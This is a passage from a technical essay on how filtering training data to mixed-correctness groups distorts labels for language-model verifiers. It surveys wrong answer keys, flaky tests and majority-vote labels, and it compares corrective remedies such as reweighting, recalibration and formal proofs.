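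In the same data, 33.0% of groups were mixed, and so would pass the filter, under exact text matching, compared with 35.2% under more lenient matching. The stricter checker therefore made more mixed groups uniform than uniform groups mixed, which fits the idea that grading errors often affect a whole group. However, the net difference is small for this solver and doesn't show how many groups changed in each direction.

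### Wrong keys and unreliable tests

When the solver is strong, the mixed-correctness filter often drops queries with wrong answer keys, because none of the sampled solutions match the key. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 solutions to each of 128 GSM8K problems. Llama-3-70B matched the key at least once on every problem but one. That problem asks for a boy's father's average loss over three horse races, and its key is $3 because of an arithmetic error. The right answer is $3.50. With Llama-3-70B as the solver, the filter would drop this problem.

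The smaller Llama-3-8B sometimes answered $3, but in no more than 10% of its samples. If it did so 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight samples would pass the filter. The labels in those groups are backwards because $3 is marked correct and $3.50 is marked wrong. Whether a faulty query does damage can therefore depend on the solver.

Wrong answer keys are not rare in difficult collections. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Some developers test a key by checking whether a strong solver agrees with it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, accepted a question if a single sampled solution matched its key. This covered about 80% of the data, and four more tries at the rest added another 8%. The remaining 12% presumably includes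 both questions with wrong keys and questions that were too hard. Extra tries let more hard questions through, but they also raise the chance that a mistaken solution will match a wrong key.

Programming tasks have the same problem, with tests in place of an answer key. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited tasks used to train a solver and found that most of the tasks the solver never completed had a test that rejects correct fixes. Filtering by pass rate removed these tasks but left the faulty ones that the solver sometimes completed. The researchers disabled the faulty checks on 20 such tasks and reran the tests, and 30% of the solutions that had failed now passed. At least one of these solutions appeared in 26 of the 49 mixed groups, so the tests caused at least some of the apparent disagreement in over half of those groups.

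Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on the next. For 30 of them this happened with the official solution, so eight identical copies of a correct program could form a mixed group. Faulty queries are hard to identify by inspecting failures one by one, because the inspector must decide whether the solver or the task is to blame. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that weaker models blamed the task too often.

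### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Labelling solutions by their final answers alone is a problem only if users rely on the verifier to judge the argument as well as the answer.

The filter probably raises the share of right answers that are reached by luck. Suppose a solver reasons soundly with probability a, and otherwise reaches the right answer by luck 5% of the time. Luck then accounts for only 0.6% of its right answers if a is 0.9, but 31% if a is 0.1. The filter removes many of the easy queries, where nearly all right answers come from sound reasoning, and keeps more of the queries where luck accounts for a larger share. It can even keep a query on which the solver never reasons soundly, if one of the sampled solutions is right by luck.

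In two studies, solutions with correct final answers contained faulty reasoning more often when the problems were harder. Human annotators for *ProcessBench* (2024) found false steps in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for the competition problems of MATH, and 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, both olympiad-level sets. Brown and colleagues compared problems within GSM8K. They found sound reasoning behind all 30 correct answers they checked on problems where Llama-3-8B had a pass rate above 75%. On the harder problems, excluding the one with the wrong answer key, 6 of the 72 correct answers had faulty reasoning.

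Newer models still make reasoning errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to 79 of the physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of those 24, so the count depends a good deal on one person's judgement. Any false statement counted as an error, whether or not the answer depended on it.

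### Do hard cases collect wrong labels?

When developers select the cases a model appears to get wrong, they also select cases where the model is right and the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels on a set of yes/no questions are wrong, and the model answers 90% of questions correctly, whether or not the label is correct. Its answer conflicts with a wrong label on 4.5% of all questions and with a right label on 9.5%, so 32% of its apparent failures are label errors. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the share is 84%.

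*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) found that many of a vision-language model's apparent failures came from faulty queries. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, answered pairs of yes/no questions about images, such as whether a car is above or below a skateboard. A pair counted as a failure if either answer conflicted with the stored label. One author audited 100 failures and found 45 real errors by the model, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous pairs.

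In a sample drawn regardless of failure, the author's answers conflicted with the stored labels on 153 of 920 pairs, or 16.6%. This excludes pairs the author couldn't answer, so a fairer comparison also excludes the ambiguous failures, which gives 37 of 82 failures, or 45%.

They then trained the model on 12,000 failures without checking the labels. Its accuracy on 747 pairs that a person had labelled independently fell from 87.4% to 80.8%. Most of this drop came from negated questions about absent objects, where accuracy fell from 88% to 4%. Accuracy rose to 92.4% when the model was trained instead on failures whose labels a panel of three AI models had confirmed. Selecting failures brought little benefit on this test, since training on confirmed pairs chosen regardless of whether the model had failed on them gave 92.0%.

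The 37% figure does not apply to verifiers trained with the mixed-correctness filter, because this model did not verify sampled solutions and its questions were selected by a different rule. Qi and Wang's rule keeps a question that the model always answers "wrongly", whereas the mixed-correctness filter drops it. The mixed-correctness filter should therefore let through fewer wrong labels when the solver is strong and consistent.

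### Labels by majority vote

Without an answer key, developers can label a question with its most common sampled answer, but this label is unreliable when the samples disagree. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write mathematics questions and another to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times. *R-Zero* keeps the question if the most common answer appears three to seven times, and treats that answer as correct.

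The labels got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. A fixed solver's accuracy fell from 59% to 53% to 47%, so the questions were getting harder. The majority labels' accuracy fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. A separate check with Gemini found lower label accuracy, which fell from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, for VisPlay, a related system that works with images.

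A verifier trained on these labels would learn to predict the majority answer. When that answer is wrong, the solutions that reach it count as correct and any right solution counts as wrong.

Huang and colleagues regard their filter as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. Removing the filter lowered the solver's average score from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% in general reasoning. But the filter's upper limit of seven matching answers also discards the questions with the strongest majorities, whose labels are usually the most reliable.

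The filter kept badly posed questions more often than valid ones. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether R-Zero's questions were valid, meaning free of missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguous definitions. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was 27.6% among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter. In that round, a valid question was therefore about 0.6 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. A filter can improve the difficulty of the training questions while lowering their quality, so this result is compatible with the benefit Huang and colleagues measured.

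To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained a solver on each of two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version had 766 valid questions and 507 invalid ones. The repaired version kept the valid questions and fixed the invalid ones, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The solver trained on the repaired version averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for the solver trained on the original.

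## How can the distortion be corrected?

If a verifier learns from absolute labels, the simplest correction is not to filter. When an answer key is available, dropping uniform groups saves only training compute. If that saving matters, or if someone else has already filtered the data, developers have six remedies, each of which corrects a different part of the distortion.

| Remedy | Repairs | Leaves | Main cost |
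|---|---|---|---|
| Train on fresh samples | Labels within each query | Changed mix of queries, missing queries | More sampling and labelling |
| Keep and weight some uniform groups | Labels, mix and missing queries, on average | Nothing systematic | Noisier training |
| Weight survivors by inverse survival chance | Mix of queries | Labels, missing queries | Accurate pass rates |
| Recalibrate on unfiltered data | Average level of the scores | Errors that differ by query | An unfiltered labelled sample |
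| Sample from several solvers | Some missing queries | Errors that the solvers share | More models to run, and a different base rate |
| Check answers by formal proof | Labels based only on agreement | Answers that the system cannot prove | Translation and proof search |

### Fresh samples

Developers can correct the distortion in the labels within each query by sampling fresh solutions to the surviving queries, provided they also keep the new groups whose labels are all the same. In the worked pool, sampling eight fresh solutions to each of the 4,677 surviving queries would add 37,416 solutions to the original 80,000, so developers would have to sample and label 47% more.

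Developers can avoid that drawback by splitting each group of eight solutions in half. They keep the second four if the first four are mixed, and the first four if the second four are mixed, so no solution influences its own selection. But groups of four are more often all correct or all incorrect, which shifts the distribution of queries further. Queries with a pass rate of 0.5 make up 20% of the pool but 54% of the training set, compared with 42% when the filter uses all eight solutions.

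Neither version brings back queries that the solver always or never gets right.

### A weighted fraction of the uniform groups

Developers can instead keep every mixed group and a random fraction r of the uniform ones, and multiply the loss on each uniform group they keep by 1/r. If a uniform group has loss L, it contributes L/r with probability r and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is

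r · (L/r) + (1 − r) · 0 = L.

That is what it would have contributed without a filter, so the expected training loss is the same as on the full data, whatever the verifier's current scores.

With r = 0.1 and 46.8% of groups mixed, the training set is 46.8% + 0.1 × 53.2% = 52.1% of the pool. It includes about 532 of the original 5,323 uniform groups, each counted ten times. Among the easy queries, including these groups raises the weighted share of correct solutions from 85.1% back to 95%.

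This correction adds variance. Random selection gives a uniform group's contribution a variance of L²(1/r − 1), which is L² at r = 0.5 and 9L² at r = 0.1. This hardly matters for groups the verifier already scores well, because L is small. But an all-wrong group that the verifier confidently accepts has a large loss, and at r = 0.1 training counts it either ten times or not at all. At that rate, a batch of 32 contains only about three uniform groups on average, and they carry more than half the total weight.

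A sensible compromise is to keep every all-wrong group and a tenth of the all-correct ones. This would use 70% of the pool in the worked example, and the large weights would fall only on solutions that are probably easy for a pretrained verifier.

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google used the same method to predict clicks on advertisements. Google kept every search query on which a user had clicked at least one advertisement, plus a fraction r of the others, each weighted by 1/r. Like the mixed-correctness filter, this rule selects whole queries by their labels. Even fairly aggressive subsampling had very little effect on accuracy, and the exact value of r mattered little. However, the model was a very large logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model.

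In *InfoBatch*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks. In each pass through the data, they randomly skipped some of the examples with below-average loss and gave the rest of those examples more weight to compensate. They used the full data for the last eighth of training, because an example skipped near the end has little chance of returning. This reduced the computation needed to train image models by 40% and to instruction-tune a LLaMA language model by 20%, with no loss of performance. Using a fixed score to permanently discard half the examples in one image collection lowered performance by 7.2%. Verifier developers could likewise draw a new random tenth of the uniform groups for each pass, since they have already labelled all of those groups.

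Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this correction to solvers in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*. They ranked prompts by how much signal each had given GRPO in the previous pass, skipped each prompt in the lower half with probability 0.9, and reweighted the rest. They pruned individual solutions in a similar way. Qwen3-4B trained 2.37 times faster, and its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.8%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary GRPO.

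The speed-up is convincing, but the weights are a poor explanation for the higher accuracy, since they are meant to reproduce ordinary training on average. Half of the improvement comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. A rival method that prunes prompts without reweighting reached 35.1%, but it differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

None of these experiments measured calibration. With a ranking loss the method is pointless.

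### Inverse-probability weights

Someone who downloads a filtered data set does not have the uniform groups, but can weight each surviving query by 1/S, where S is its chance of surviving the filter. With groups of eight solutions, the weight is 3.0 at a pass rate of 0.95 and 1.01 at 0.5. In the worked pool, this weighting restores the original mix of 50% easy, 20% medium and 30% hard queries.

Giving every solution in a group the same weight doesn't restore the labels. Easy queries still look too hard and hard ones too easy, and the overall base rate becomes 57.0% instead of 59%.

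Weighting each solution by the inverse of its chance of surviving the filter would also correct the balance of labels. If each solution has a p = 0.95 chance of being correct and k = 8 are sampled per query, correct solutions get a weight of 3.3 and incorrect ones 1.0, which brings the share of correct solutions back to 95%.

Both versions need each query's true pass rate, and the surviving group gives a poor estimate of it. At most seven of its eight solutions are correct, so a query weight calculated from the group is at most about 1.5. The right weight is 3.0 at p = 0.95 and about 125 at p = 0.999. A better estimate requires many more samples, and developers who have those could train on them instead. Even with exact pass rates, a single group with a weight of 125 could dominate a batch. At p = 0 or p = 1 the query never survives, so weighting cannot make up for its absence.

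Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) prove in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that their weights give an unbiased estimate of the average loss over a pool if every example has some chance of selection. If some examples have no chance, the estimate leaves out their share of the loss. For example, if a solver never solves 10% of the queries and the verifier's average loss on those is 2.0, the estimated loss is 0.2 too low, however carefully developers weight the rest. Farquhar and colleagues recommend picking at random with some small probability and following the usual selection rule otherwise. Keeping a random fraction of the uniform groups also gives every query some chance of selection.

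Active learning is an easier setting in one respect. It selects examples without seeing their labels, so the weights only have to correct the mix of examples.

Removing the bias with the weights improved linear regression, but it slightly worsened the test loss and accuracy of a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. Farquhar and colleagues argue that selecting hard examples makes the loss look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. The two errors partly cancel, so removing one can make the model worse. This is most likely when a flexible model has little data, so the risk may be lower for a verifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled solutions.

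Long training can also reduce the effect of importance weights, including those on retained uniform groups. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect at first, but after enough passes most of the weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. A network that can fit every training label no longer has to trade off one example against another. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades.

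This is probably a minor problem for a verifier trained on its data only once or twice. A verifier that had fitted every label would also score its training solutions close to 0 or 1, and would have calibration problems regardless of the weights.

*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) offers mildly encouraging evidence from solver training. It samples solutions unevenly and uses weights to correct for this. In tests on three models trained with GRPO, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 2.8 points. In the small-scale runs, ordinary GRPO also did better than a version that replaced uniform groups with mixed ones, so the larger runs omitted that filter.

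### Recalibration on unfiltered data

Recalibration corrects the verifier's scores without changing the verifier. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, which makes all the scores more or less extreme. Isotonic regression fits the increasing curve that best maps scores to outcomes. Both need labelled solutions from unfiltered data. Developers can get these without extra labelling by setting aside a random tenth of the groups before filtering.

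Temperature scaling cannot correct even a simple change in the base rate. It divides a score's log-odds by a constant, so a score of 0.5, which has log-odds of zero, stays at 0.5. Isotonic regression can change that score, but it gives every 0.5 the same new value.

The filter's errors differ by query, so a single correction value may not be enough. Suppose a verifier's scores account for each query's difficulty and fit the filtered labels perfectly. With eight sampled solutions per query, a solution scored at 0.5 is 77% likely to be correct if the query's pass rate is 0.95, and 23% likely if the pass rate is 0.05. If the two cases are equally common, the best single correction curve for all queries leaves the score at 0.5. Overall calibration looks perfect at that score, even though every estimate there is off by 27 points.

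McMahan and colleagues used a separate correction curve for each slice of their data, and judged success by whether predictions were calibrated across many ways of slicing it. Verifier developers could slice by subject, or by how many of the solver's samples share an answer, since both are known before anyone checks the answer. Using more slices requires more labels. The slice where all samples agree contains both easy queries and self-consistent errors, so its curve will be right on average but cannot separate the two.

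Recalibration is still the easiest remedy. A verifier trained with a ranking loss needs it before anyone reads its scores as probabilities, whether or not developers filtered its data. But recalibrating with an increasing curve cannot improve how well the verifier ranks solutions to the same query, so it won't repair anything the verifier failed to learn.

### Several solvers

Suppose solver A always gets a query wrong and solver B gets it right half the time. Eight solutions from A are all wrong, so they never form a mixed group. If four solutions come from each solver instead, the group is mixed with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and A's repeated error then enters the training set labelled as incorrect.

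In Montgomery and colleagues' validation data, a single large solver gave uniform results on 41% of the problems on which their ten solvers together had given mixed results. Those problems had all passed the ten-solver filter, so we can't use the figure to estimate what share of all uniform groups would become mixed if the solutions came from several solvers.

Adding a second model's answers helps less when both models fail on the same queries. Even if two models rarely repeat the same error, as Tan and colleagues found, the second may still give a different wrong answer. For example, adding Dream's answers would get at most a tenth of LLaDA's repeated errors past a mixed-correctness filter.

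Mixing solvers also changes the base rate. In the example with A and B, a quarter of the solutions are correct on average before filtering. If the verifier later judges only A's solutions, none of which is correct, it will tend to be overconfident. Developers can avoid this by using both solvers to choose the queries and then training on fresh solutions from A alone, including the uniform groups. This requires a second round of sampling, but it would also stop the verifier from simply learning which solver's style to trust.

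### A formal proof in place of agreement

When a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, majority voting labels that answer correct. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote to propose an answer but requires a proof before rewarding it. The method trains a solver rather than a verifier, but it could also supply labels for training a verifier.

The solver writes eight solutions to a problem, and the system takes the most common final answer. One language model translates the problem and that answer into a formal statement in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A second model checks that the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with the proved answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

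A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof search may have failed. In that case the system uses a fallback called ResZero, which sets the most common answer aside and compares the rest with one another. Let α be the share of solutions that gave the most common answer. Each of them earns −cα + cα², with c = 0.01. Each remaining solution earns

α(z − z̄) + cα²,

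where z is the share of the other remaining solutions that agree with it and z̄ is the average of z. Suppose four solutions give answer A, three give B and one gives C. The A solutions earn −0.0025 each, the B solutions +0.086 and the C solution −0.248. The rewards add up to zero. ResZero therefore does little to discourage the unproved favourite and mainly encourages the runner-up, which nobody has proved either.

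Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 competition problems. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
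| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

With ResZero, the system performed as well as one trained on an answer key. Rewarding the majority answer whenever the proof failed was worse than using the majority vote throughout, perhaps because the majority is wrong more often in the unproved cases.

The proof system has three weaknesses as a source of verifier labels. One is that only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, although this was higher than the 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. Lean itself doesn't accept false proofs, so Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the translation into Lean, which can produce a provable statement that differs from the original problem.

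The system also misses correct answers, and probably misses more of them on hard problems. It accepted 88.0% of correct answers overall, but the translator produced a valid Lean statement for 97.1% of problems in one fairly easy collection and only 66.7% of those from AIME 2025. Developers who treated every unproved answer as wrong would make hard queries look harder than they are. The system checks only the most common answer in each group, and in 5% to 9% of groups that answer was wrong and a less common one was right.

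Self-consistent errors remain unlabelled. If all eight solutions give the same unproved answer, ResZero gives each a reward of zero, so the solver learns nothing from the group but is not rewarded for an error. To use such a group as a negative example for a verifier, developers would need evidence that the answer is wrong, such as a disproof, which JURY-RL does not look for.

Proofs are also slow. At the start of training, they added about 200 seconds to each 100-second step, but the system stores its results, so it has less to prove later.

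### A direct test

A direct test of the filter needs one pool of queries, one solver and one labelling budget. Suppose developers label the 80,000 solutions in the worked pool and train the same verifier with cross-entropy in four ways:

- on all 80,000 solutions
- on the 37,416 or so in mixed groups
- on a random sample of groups with the same total number of solutions as the mixed groups
- on split groups, where each half decides whether to keep the other.

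Comparing the mixed groups with the full data shows whether filtering is worthwhile once the labels exist. Comparing the mixed groups with the random sample, at the same number of updates, controls for the amount of data. The split groups show how much of any damage comes from distorted labels. Bondarenko and colleagues trained a small verifier on 16 solutions to each of about 7,300 competition problems, sampled in the same way as the solutions it would later judge. The unfiltered versions could follow this setup, which takes little compute. Each version needs several random seeds, given how far the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues diverged.

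The test queries should be unfiltered, and the results should show calibration separately for all-correct, mixed and all-wrong groups. Garg and colleagues already split their verifier's accuracy by whether one, both or neither of two solutions was correct. Splitting calibration this way is more likely to mislead. A verifier that rightly gives each solution a 95% chance of being correct looks underconfident in an all-correct group, and any score above zero looks overconfident in an all-wrong group.

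Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated an ideal forecast and one that was always far too high. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the other. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the bad forecast looked better. Splitting the cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by predicted value and averaging the outcomes in each group, much as ECE does.

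A second set of samples solves this problem. Developers would use eight solutions to classify each test query as all-correct, mixed or all-wrong, and then measure ECE on eight new solutions. In the worked pool, about 95% of the new solutions to "all-correct" queries would be correct, as would about 5% of those to "all-wrong" queries. A calibrated verifier's scores would match both figures.

If the derivations hold, a verifier that recognises difficulty and trains on the mixed groups will average closer to 85% and 15%, and one trained on the split groups will be close to the correct figures. Real pools also contain queries that the solver never gets right. If both verifiers are overconfident on these queries but the one trained on the random sample is not, the likelier cause is their absence from training, and fresh samples alone would not fix the overconfidence.
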